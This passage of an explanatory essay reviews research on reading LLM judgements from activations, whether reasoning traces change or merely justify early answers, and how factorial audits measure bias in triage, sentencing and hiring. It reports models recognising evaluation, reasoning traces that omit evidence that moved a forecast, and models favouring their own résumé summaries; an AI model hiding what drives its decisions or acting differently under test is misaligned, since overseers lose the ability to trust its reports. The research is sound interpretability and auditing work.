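The probe also kept working when the model had to reply with letters or a sentence instead of "yes" and "no". It did worse when the meaning of the replies changed. The same probe's AUROC fell from 0.815 when the question was "Is the proposed answer correct?" to 0.650 when it was "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

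The toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose the first activation tracks how urgent the case is, and the second tracks how likely the model is to write "yes". Under "Is this an emergency?", both are higher on average for emergencies, and the probe's direction (2, 2) uses both. If the question changes to "Is this routine?", the second activation might flip around its midpoint, from x₂ to 2 − x₂. The average emergency would then move from (3, 2) to (3, 0), and the average routine message from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Both averages would score 6, and the AUROC over the six messages would drop from 1 to 0.5, although the urgency in the first activation hasn't changed.

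Jang and colleagues repair the probe by finding the directions that change with the instruction and deleting them. For each input i they record the activations under two instructions, a and b, and take the difference:

dᵢ = hᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾ − hᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾

Since the input is the same, whatever remains in dᵢ comes from the instruction. They subtract the average difference, and then use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading directions become the columns of a matrix E and span what they call the *expression subspace*. They keep only directions that come out nearly the same in two separate halves of the data, typically eight of them. If w is the original probe, the repaired one is

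w′ = (I − EEᵀ) w

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. EEᵀw is the part of w that lies inside the expression subspace, so the formula subtracts that part and keeps the rest. Jang and colleagues call what w′ reads the *isolated judgement*.

In the toy network, the differences between the two questions are all multiples of (0, 1), so E is that single direction:

w′ = (2, 2) − (0, 2) = (2, 0)

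The repaired probe uses only urgency. Its AUROC is 0.94 under both questions, which is slightly lower than before the repair on the original question and much higher on the negated one. Finding E required no labels, only the same messages under two instructions, but fitting w still required labels.

For the real models, Jang and colleagues found E from pairs of response formats and from negated questions in *other* tasks. They did not use the negated question about correctness or the reversed answer codes. The table gives the AUROC against the true labels. The last column shows a new probe fitted directly to that row's question, as a rough upper limit.

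| What the model had to answer | Model's verdict | Original probe | Isolated judgement | Probe fitted to this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| Is the answer incorrect? | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correct, coded as "No" | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correct, coded as "False" | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correct, coded as "0" | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
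| Entailment, negated question | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The last two rows come from separate tasks, in which the models judged whether one statement follows from another (entailment) and whether a response is safe. The original probe scored 0.866 and 0.903 on these tasks with the ordinary questions. Its scores fell to chance when the questions were negated, and the repair recovered nearly all of the loss.

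Deleting the same number of random directions did not improve the probe, and deleting the directions along which the activations vary most made it worse. The method also worked on models added later. In Qwen2.5-32B, the original probe's score fell to 0.42 when the question was negated, while the isolated judgement scored within 0.007 of a newly fitted probe.

A simpler fix may be for a clinic to read a middle layer, where the original kind of probe scores slightly lower under the ordinary question but its score changes little with the wording. Halfway through the network, it scored about 0.78 under the ordinary question, the negated question and the "No" coding. Nine-tenths of the way through, it scored 0.813 under the ordinary question and 0.632 under the negated one.

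### Whose judgement is it?

High scores against the true labels show that the activations carry information about which answers are correct, but not that this information is the model's opinion. Jang and colleagues therefore also fitted a probe to the model's own yes/no verdicts, removed the expression subspace, and applied the probe while the model was answering the negated question. The probe predicted the model's verdict on the ordinary question with a median AUROC of 0.924, but its verdict on the negated question with only 0.675. Where the two verdicts contradicted each other, the probe matched the ordinary one with 0.953.

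Such contradictions were common. On one broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's two verdicts expressed the same judgement only 29% of the time. The finding means that many of these reversals happened between the judgement and the reply. But an ordinary verdict can still be affected by the kind of pull towards one word that Huang measured, so it may not reflect the judgement alone.

Steering gives some causal evidence that the original probe's direction influences the verdict. Jang and colleagues added the direction to the activations three-quarters of the way through the network, scaling it by the activations' standard deviation along it. Each standard deviation added raised the logit for "correct" relative to "incorrect" by 2.39 with yes/no answers, by 1.30 when A meant correct, and by 0.46 when B did. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect. But going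 from subtracting one standard deviation to adding one raised the share of "correct" verdicts by only 9.3, 4.3 and 2.7 percentage points respectively, evidently because most verdicts were too far from the boundary to flip.

The isolated direction has not been tested this way. Jang and colleagues steered with the original direction, and they leave open whether judgement and expression have separate causal roles. Their experiments also cover only yes-or-no judgements, with verdicts of a word or a short sentence, in open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models checked quiz answers and short texts, which is quite different from deciding about a patient. But for questions of this form, I think the evidence is good enough to say that a model's judgement can differ from its verdict.

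### When the direction belongs to the prompt

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) gives a reason to be more careful. It examines probes for *test awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being evaluated. Researchers usually build these probes by writing one set of prompts that announce an evaluation and another set that look like ordinary use, then taking the difference between the two sets' average activations. The method doesn't specify how to word the prompts.

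Noël wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six descriptions of ordinary use, and wrapped the same task text in all 36 combinations. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). Directions built from different pairs of wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

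The conclusions changed with the wording too. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether the probe's score rises or falls with model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël found that the score tended to rise with size in 21 of the 36 combinations and fall in the other 15, with correlations from −0.99 to 0.94. Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between the models. A large part came from changes in the models' ranking from one wording to another, which more test questions cannot fix. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine wordings, assuming the models differ as much as the published results suggest.

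The probes did poorly on the controls as well. A classifier given only word counts separated the test items with an AUROC of 0.993, because one group consisted of multiple-choice questions and the other of real users' requests. Noël also rebuilt a published probe with randomly flipped labels, so that its direction carried no information about evaluation. The resulting directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

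Noël's main numbers come from four models in one family, though two other families showed the same general pattern with different magnitudes. The criticism is of the probes, so models may well represent being tested even if these probes measure it badly.

This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues, whose probes kept working under new wordings. I think the results differ because the test-awareness studies compared activations from different prompts, so the direction also captured every other difference between those prompts. Jang and colleagues compared different cases under the same prompt, so the wording mostly cancelled out. Even then, their probe failed when the question was negated. A clinic should therefore fit its probe on messages that share an instruction, repeat this with several instructions, and report every result. If the directions disagree, the probes are measuring the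 prompt, and the clinic shouldn't call the result the model's judgement of the patient.

### One axis for "good" and "true"

A probe can give stable results across prompts and still measure something broader than the judgement it is named after. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that models use one internal axis, which they call the *valence-assent axis*, for many kinds of judgement, including what is good and what is true.

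Researchers asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then found the direction along which its activations varied most, without using any labels. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice.

Steering along this axis changed how positive the model found news headlines, and whether it chose "correct" over "incorrect" when the prompt gave no reason to prefer either. It did not significantly affect the choice between "apple" and "banana". When Lu and colleagues steered against the right answer on a question about alphabetical order, the model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by falsely stating that "i" comes before "h". The researchers found similar axes in seven other models.

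The evidence for a *single* axis is weaker. Lu and colleagues derived one new axis from judgements of whether words are positive and another from judgements of whether simple statements about the alphabet are true. Scores along these axes correlated with scores along the original one at 0.964 and 0.995, which Lu and colleagues describe as near-perfect alignment. But the new axes had cosine similarities of only 0.556 and 0.640 with the original, or angles of more than 50 degrees.

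Both sets of numbers can be right. If a set of cases varies mainly along one line, almost any two directions will rank the cases in nearly the same order, even when the directions are quite different. The scores would agree on these cases but might disagree on others. So "good" and "true" overlap substantially inside these models, and steering one affects the other, but they don't share one direction.

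The axis tracks something closer to agreement than to truth. On the alphabet task, scores along the axis predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones in seven of the eight models. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 1.000 for its own answers and 0.706 for the truth. The axis is therefore a better candidate for "the model's judgement" than a probe that only predicts facts. It is also less specific, because endorsing a political opinion and accepting a sum as correct push the activations in a similar direction.

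The clinic's probe for "emergency" may therefore be detecting agreement with the statement in the prompt. In Lu and colleagues' main task, option A always meant support, so their design cannot fully separate a favourable judgement from a tendency to assent. Jang and colleagues' negated questions can help, because negating the question reverses the model's answer without changing the patient's condition. If the probe gives the man with the tight chest equally high scores under "Is this an emergency?" and "Is this routine?", it is probably detecting his condition. If the score is high only when the model's answer is "yes", the probe is detecting assent.

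## Whether written reasoning changes the first judgement

The clinic's model may write several paragraphs about the man with the tight chest before answering "emergency". If it would have answered "emergency" anyway, those paragraphs did not change the answer, however sensible they look. Researchers check this by comparing the answer a model gives when forced to respond immediately with the one it gives after reasoning. They also cut the reasoning off at successive points and force an answer at each, or apply a probe to the model's activations as the reasoning proceeds. The results depend heavily on the task.

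### Forecasts that reasoning mostly confirms

Sarfati and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, and Eternis, which builds forecasting models. They tested two Eternis models, EF-8B and EF-32B, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question about a future event, some background and usually a handful of news articles. One question was which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper facing a terror charge. The model had to give an answer and state how likely that answer was to be right.

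The forced-answer experiments used EF-32B, with ten forced and ten reasoned answers per question. The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the 302 main test questions. The match fell to 64% and 56% on two sets of Al Jazeera questions that differed from the training data. Reasoning also had little effect on the model's stated confidence, with a correlation of 0.90 between forced and reasoned confidence on the main questions.

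Reasoning changed about a third of the answers but raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, so most of the changes evidently did not help. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and kept it 72% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, it presumably switched to another wrong answer.

Reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged can still be useful as a check, just as a doctor can usefully double-check a diagnosis that turns out to be correct. But here the check rarely caught errors. When the forced answer was wrong, the right answer was usually missing from the model's candidates, so another article would probably have helped more than further reasoning.

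Sarfati and colleagues used this to save computation. They used a small classifier, based on the spread of the forced probabilities, to determine whether EF-32B answered immediately or reasoned first. This cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. They suggest that reasoning helps mainly on questions of moderate uncertainty, but the evidence for that is thin. Reasoning raised accuracy by two points in the most certain third of questions and by four points in each of the other thirds, with only about 100 questions per group.

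### What a probe reads before the writing starts

The probe experiments used the smaller model, EF-8B, which answered correctly about 37% of the time, while its stated confidence averaged about 50%. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the model's final answer would be correct. Probes that read activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe they chose, which read activations late in the reasoning trace, scored 0.756.

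The probe predicts whether the model will be right, not which answer it will give, so it doesn't show that the forecast was fixed before the reasoning started. At that point the activations are the same for every run of a question, so a probe can only separate easy questions from hard ones. EF-8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the articles contained a likely answer. The forced answering, which comes from the larger model, is better evidence for an early forecast.

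The late probe ranked forecasts no better than EF-8B's stated confidence did (0.756 against 0.758), but it was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. On the Al Jazeera questions, both errors rose, to 0.140 for the probe and 0.178 for the stated confidence. The probe's calibration advantage was larger in two general-purpose models that Eternis had not trained. The errors for the probe and the stated confidence were 0.054 and 0.287 in GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 and 0.255 in GLM-4.5-Air.

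Sarfati and colleagues take this to mean that the model has a good internal estimate that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. That may be so, but the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on thousands of real outcomes and the researchers had not adjusted the stated confidence in the same way. They did adjust it in a separate mathematics experiment, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained in calibration. The adjusted confidence then had a slightly lower error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe still ranked answers better.

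### Removing an article

To test whether the reasoning trace reflects the evidence behind a forecast, the researchers took 354 questions and removed one news article at a time. They ran EF-8B three times on each version and compared its average stated probability with and without the article. They also measured how much the wording of the trace changed, and subtracted the change they would expect from running the same prompt again.

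Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it would have by chance, so someone comparing the two traces would have had no sign that the article mattered. Across all removals, the correlation between changes in the forecast and changes in the text was only 0.215.

The correctness probe's estimate did shift in the 107 silent cases, by 0.065 on average, and it moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of them. When the researchers combined the removals with a second experiment, the probe's shifts correlated with the model's at 0.565 and went in the same direction in 83.6% of cases.

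The paper calls the probe a "lie detector", which is too strong. Its text measure counts overlapping words and characters, so a trace could lose its one decisive sentence and still count as unchanged. An average over three runs is also noisy, so some of the five-point shifts may be due to chance, which could move the probe and the stated probability together. The 23% is therefore a rough estimate of how often a source can affect a forecast without visibly affecting the reasoning, not a rate of deception.

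The second experiment added evidence instead of removing it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and the researchers inserted it among the real ones. EF-8B adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%). The reasoning looks much more faithful here than in the first experiment, but checking for a mention is a weaker test, because a trace can cite all five articles without showing which ones affected the forecast.

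### Recall questions and harder ones

Answers to forecasting questions often depend on information that the model either has or lacks. *Reasoning Theater* used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to compare questions that mostly require recall with harder questions that require several steps. The recall questions came from MMLU-Redux, a broad test of general knowledge, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

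Three methods were used to predict the model's eventual answer at each point in a trace: an attention-pooling probe on the activations, a forced answer, and a monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and could reply that the model had not yet indicated an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model is still writing as though the question were open after its internal judgement has settled.

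The researchers compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the trace went on. A difference near zero means both rose at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS showed a weaker contrast between the two question types, with differences of 0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science.

When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the phrase "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option more than 90% from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe first favoured the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model noted the difference between the two versions, and then both the text and the probe switched to a new answer.

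Expressions of doubt in the text (backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations) were about twice as common per step when the probe was not confident throughout. But they sometimes came before the probe changed and sometimes after, depending on the model and the test, so a "wait" in the trace doesn't show that the judgement changed there.

Some probing studies report that models commit even earlier. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) summarises one that decoded the final answer just before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, and flipped more than half of the answers by steering. However, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a model is often about to mention an answer, so a probe placed just before the mention may detect the coming word instead of a decision. It recommends training a second probe to predict the next answer mentioned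 and comparing the two. In one such comparison on MMLU, the final answer was the dominant signal for Qwen3-8B, so this objection does not overturn the result for recall questions.

On harder questions, the content of the reasoning clearly matters. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut the traces of five open models at every tenth of their length and forced a one-letter answer each time. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy ranged from 31% to 42% with no reasoning and from 49% to 73% with the full trace. They then replaced each trace with other text of the same length:

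| Text in place of the reasoning | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

The ranges cover all five models on GPQA-Diamond and a second test, MMLU-Pro. They rule out the idea that a model only needs more tokens before it answers. Reasoning also turned 7% to 11% of the GPQA-Diamond answers from right to wrong. The models grew more confident in both right and wrong answers, so a confident conclusion doesn't mean the reasoning helped.

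In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which reasoning takes effect. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning trace and found that its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, then stayed high. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the test, and 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's. Its timing depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task, which complicates the contrast in *Reasoning Theater*.

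Scalena and colleagues tested how the text before and after the jump affects the answer by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers in the text up to the jump, the model kept its original answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they altered the text after it. With half of the numbers altered, it kept its answer 27% and 72% of the time, respectively. They describe the later text as having "little to no impact", but altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers, so it still has some influence.

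Their study also can't show how often a first judgement survives reasoning, because they kept only traces where the forced answer was wrong and the reasoning greatly raised the probability of the right one. The results describe when reasoning changes an answer, in cases where it does.

### When the first guess gets in the way

A first guess can affect the reasoning even when the model ends up rejecting it. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to count letters, solve logic puzzles and answer competition mathematics problems. For each question, they collected one answer with full reasoning and 64 forced answers, which gave a distribution of first guesses. They then measured how far the guesses were from the reasoned answer.

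The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1. The last column compares the half of the questions where the guesses were furthest from the reasoned answer with the half where they were closest.

| Task | Accuracy of first guess | Accuracy after reasoning | Extra length when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters (Chinese prompts) | 55.8% | 99.2% | 32% |
| Logic puzzles | 29.4% | 54.0% | 42% |
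| AIME 2024 mathematics problems | 3.3% | 76.7% | 24% |

Traces were longer when the model's first guess was further off, and the extra length came after the model had first reached an answer, as it kept rechecking. The text before that point was about the same length however far off the guess was, which suggests that harder questions don't fully explain the longer traces. In one example, a model's first guess for the number of r's in "strawberry" was two. It counted three, then wrote that it might be making a mistake and started again.

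Dang and colleagues tested the cause with two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model. In the first, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the trace reached an answer. The model then had to decide from its own reasoning whether to go on. On the AIME 2024 problems, traces averaged 10,796 tokens with the question and 7,706 without it, and the first answer came after 5,023 tokens. The intervention therefore removed this share of the later text:

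(10,796 − 7,706) / (10,796 − 5,023) ≈ 0.54

The reduction was between 31% and 54% across five sets of questions. Accuracy fell by less than a point on the letter-counting tasks and rose on the harder ones. But deleting the question also prevents the model from rereading it for good reasons, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the guess.

The second intervention changed the guess itself. The researchers selected letter-counting questions that the model guessed well and fine-tuned the model on 50 rewordings of a false answer to each. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on false statements about other questions. The false answers lengthened the average trace from 356 to 455 tokens and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. On questions where the guesses were bad, fine-tuning on the correct answer shortened the average trace from 601 to 412 tokens and raised accuracy from 67.0% to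 76.6%.

This is good evidence that a first guess affects how long a model reasons and, sometimes, what it concludes. The method needs answers that are numbers or fixed options, such as "emergency" or "routine", and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear definition of a biased guess for open-ended tasks. If the clinic's model has a strong first impression that the man is fine, a long trace full of second thoughts may reflect a conflict with that impression more than the difficulty of his case.

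### Answers that have to be computed

For some tasks there seems to be no useful first judgement. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict the final answer at every token of a trace across 12 tasks. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the tasks.

One task was *parity*, in which the model has to say whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. In 7 3 7 9 7, for instance, the digit 7 appears three times, so the answer is "odd". Both models worked through the sequence one digit at a time. With one digit left to count, the probe for Qwen3-32B gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing. After the last digit, this rose to 0.94. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.51 to 0.97 at the same point.

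On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe's accuracy rose sharply near the start of the trace. Even there, the early probe was less accurate than the model's answers with its reasoning mode off. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret the early signal as a rough gist of the answer rather than the result of a complete plan that the model then writes out.

Two properties explain most of the difference between these tasks. The first is whether part of the evidence gives part of the answer. In the chest-pain message, the man's age and the tightness on the stairs each shift the probability of an emergency on their own. In parity, one uncounted digit can reverse the result, so a model that has processed four of five digits can predict the answer no better than when it started. The second property is how many steps depend on earlier steps. The fixed number of layers limits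 how many sequential operations a model can perform in one forward pass, so a longer chain needs intermediate results written into the trace.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. They had Qwen3-4B work out whether a sum of four numbers was even, writing a few lines before its verdict. At each token, they compared the total probability of continuations meaning "yes" with that of continuations meaning "no". The preference settled about 17 tokens before the verdict, in responses where the verdict came at around the 43rd token. On average, then, the model had written more than half of the text leading up to its verdict before the preference settled. On another task, where the model made more mistakes, the preference also settled early on wrong answers, so it predicted the answer the model would give, whether or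 not that answer was correct.

### Which of these tasks triage, sentencing and forecasting resemble

Triage mostly seems to resemble the tasks where the model has an answer early. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) treats triage as a risk estimate combined with a judgement of how bad each error would be, and neither part requires a long calculation. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found that when evidence arrives in stages during triage, models stay anchored to the patient's main complaint. But some clinical decisions require several dependent steps, such as adding up a risk score or working out a dose from a child's weight and kidney function. A forced answer to these would probably be poor, and a model that skipped the working could be dangerous.

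Some judgements that involve no arithmetic also form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that had to decide whether to act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the model's reasoning, a probe predicted the decision only slightly better than a classifier using only the text (an AUROC of at most 0.68, against 0.63). At the end of the reasoning, the probe's score was 0.976. Which cases are easy also depends on the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, the answers to the same recall questions were readable from the start in the largest DeepSeek model but near chance in the smallest. A clinic should therefore measure when its model reaches a decision on the kind of case the clinic handles, and measure again when it changes models.

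In the EF-32B experiments, reasoning added little accuracy to forecasting, as with recall. It might help more when a forecast is built from an explicit model, such as projecting hospital admissions from a growth rate over six weeks. Sentencing probably involves both judgement and calculation. It seems a model could decide in one pass how much weight to give a defendant's remorse, but to apply a guideline it has to add points for each aggravating factor and look up the total in a table.

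JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz studied criminal verdicts in a five-day project for ARENA, an AI safety training programme. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 92 ambiguous cases, then asked several small and mid-sized open models to reason about each case and answer "guilty" or "innocent". To track which verdict an 8-billion-parameter model favoured, they inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence of its reasoning and subtracted the logit for "guilty" from the logit for "innocent".

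In one case, the police had found 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat. The law in the case presumed that anyone with more than 28 grams intended to sell it. The man said that he used a lot and had bought in bulk for a discount. When the model wrote that the quantity was over the threshold and that he had drug paraphernalia, its leaning swung sharply towards "guilty". The next sentence gave his explanation that the scale was for his diet, and the leaning swung back to neutral. In some traces the leaning changed sides partway through, and sizeable shifts occurred even in the final sentences.

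Attention-pooling probes could track this leaning without inserting anything. After training on 16 cases, they got the direction right for up to 95% of sentences in new cases. They did poorly on other kinds of judgement, so they had probably learned something specific to these prompts.

The project suggests that reasoning can change a legal verdict, but it can't establish how often. Most of the analysis covers 18 cases that the researchers selected because each verdict came up in three to seven of the model's ten runs. One would expect late changes of verdict in such cases. In the other 74 cases, at least eight of the ten runs agreed, which is compatible with an early judgement that the reasoning rarely changed. All the cases were also synthetic and about a paragraph long, whereas a real trial can produce thousands of pages of evidence.

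### The reasoning trace as a record of the decision

A hospital or court that stores reasoning traces may treat them as a record of what the model considered and why. That is reasonable if the model needed the trace to reach its answer. For example, if it added up a risk score in the trace, an auditor can check the sum, and an error there may well have caused a wrong verdict. If the forced answer was the same and further reasoning almost never overturns it, the trace is closer to a justification for an answer the model already had. An auditor can still judge whether the reasons in it justify the decision.

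A long reasoning trace is also poor evidence that a model reasoned carefully. DeepSeek-R1 went through four options three times without changing its internal judgement, and the models that Dang and colleagues tested wrote more when their first guess was wrong. A hospital that requires its model to "consider alternatives" may get a paragraph on each alternative without any change in how the model sorts patients.

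Omissions from a model's written reasoning are harder to catch than bad arguments, because nothing in the text marks them. If a contractor in the Medicare pilot used a language model, the clinician reviewing a denial could read the model's reasoning and reject the denial if it rested on a bad argument. But to find out whether the same request would have succeeded without one irrelevant sentence, someone would have to remove the sentence and run the model again.

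## Experiments that measure which input factors move a judgement

If a researcher removes a sentence from a request and the model's answer changes, the removal may have caused the change, or the model may have given a different answer even if the request had stayed the same. The sentence may also matter in some cases but not others. So researchers repeat the comparison over many runs and cases, and often vary several features at once.

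### From a changed sentence to an odds ratio

Suppose the clinic wants to know how its model responds to two features of the chest-pain message: whether the man says the tightness gets worse on the stairs, and whether he makes spelling mistakes. It writes one version of the message for each of the four combinations and leaves everything else alone. This is a *factorial* design. The clinic runs each version 100 times in fresh conversations and counts how often the model answers "emergency". These counts are invented:

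| | No spelling mistakes | Spelling mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs not mentioned | 50 | 40 |
| Stairs mentioned | 80 | 50 |

When the spelling is correct, mentioning the stairs raises the odds of "emergency" from 50/50 to 80/20, an odds ratio of 4. When the spelling is bad, the odds rise only from 40/60 to 50/50, an odds ratio of 1.5. The model therefore responds less to this warning sign when the patient spells badly. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. If the clinic had tested spelling only in messages that don't mention the stairs, it would have found a drop of 10 "emergency" answers and missed the drop of 30 in messages that do.

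A logistic regression puts all of this into one formula, in which each factor is 1 when present and 0 when absent:

ln(odds of "emergency") = b₀ + b₁ × stairs + b₂ × mistakes + b₃ × stairs × mistakes

For these counts, b₀ is 0, b₁ is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, b₂ is ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41 and b₃, the interaction, is ln(1.5/4) ≈ −0.98. Raising e to the power of a coefficient turns it back into an odds ratio. The table would be enough for two factors, but a regression can handle a dozen. It can also give each case its own starting level, so obvious and borderline cases can be analysed together.

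The standard error of a log odds ratio is the square root of the summed reciprocals of the counts. For the stairs effect with correct spelling, that is √(1/80 + 1/20 + 1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 0.32, which gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio from 2.1 to 7.5. The interaction is less certain because it depends on all four cells. Its interval runs from 0.16 to 0.87, so the clinic could say that misspelling weakens the response to the stairs, but not by how much. All these numbers describe one man's message, so running it another thousand times would not show how the model treats other patients.

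Any difference also has to be larger than the model's ordinary variation between runs. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a clinical agent that changed its action in 8.7% of repeats of the same prompt. If swapping a patient's name changed 8% of that agent's answers, that would not be evidence of bias. Their own audit gave pain cases to 17 models in 24 configurations, varied the patient's race and sex, and compared each patient with a White man on the same case and random seed. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Responses differed far more between models and settings, with the White man receiving the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. The null result is less informative for opioid decisions than for pain ratings, because a smaller study in the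 same paper could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

### Which factors ought to matter

A regression measures the size of an effect but doesn't show whether the effect is a fault. In triage, the stairs should affect the judgement but the spelling shouldn't. The order of the answer options is part of how the question is asked and has nothing to do with the patient. If the experimenter doesn't balance such artefacts, their effects can be mistaken for judgements about the case, as happened with the apparent preference for pets in the Moral Machine scenarios.

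Many of these experiments use hiring decisions. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that the order in which candidates were listed strongly affected which one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, chose. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models were more likely to shortlist candidates whose résumé summaries they had written themselves.

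Other factors are harder to classify. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with identical work history, education and skills. All five models tested estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the versions differed in more than the name. A man might be a "technical lead" where the woman was a "people manager", and an employer could have a legitimate reason to pay them differently.

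To separate the effect of gender from that of the descriptions, Keita and colleagues varied the header (name, title and pronouns) and the descriptions independently across 300 résumés. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, and the male header detectably raised it in four. So part of the original gap came from gender alone, at least in some models, and the descriptions accounted for much of the rest.

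In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. People whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received on average $469 more than those whose own choices had caused it. Applicants who attributed their need to something like drinking received $795 more if they had sought treatment. In surveys, people judge claimants in much the same way. The experiment can't settle the moral question of whether a charity should want its model to do so.

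### Why audits of hiring disagree

The standard test for discrimination, the *correspondence* study, predates language models. Researchers send out matched applications that differ only in a signal of identity, usually the name. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago this way, and reported in 2004 that applications with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

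Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the exercise with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of applications. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a callback. Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer say nothing about a preference, so the analysis rests on the others. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443:

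gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-named candidates. So two audits can reach opposite conclusions because they tested models of different ages, though a single 2023 model is weak evidence about its whole generation.

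The age of the model can't explain everything, because audits of the same model have also disagreed. Lukk describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred female names when choosing among candidates, but gave women lower salaries when assessing them one at a time. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), non-White candidites did better than White ones when the job advertisement used inclusive language and worse when it used coded language about cultural fit. Two auditors who used different advertisements could therefore find opposite biases and both be right.

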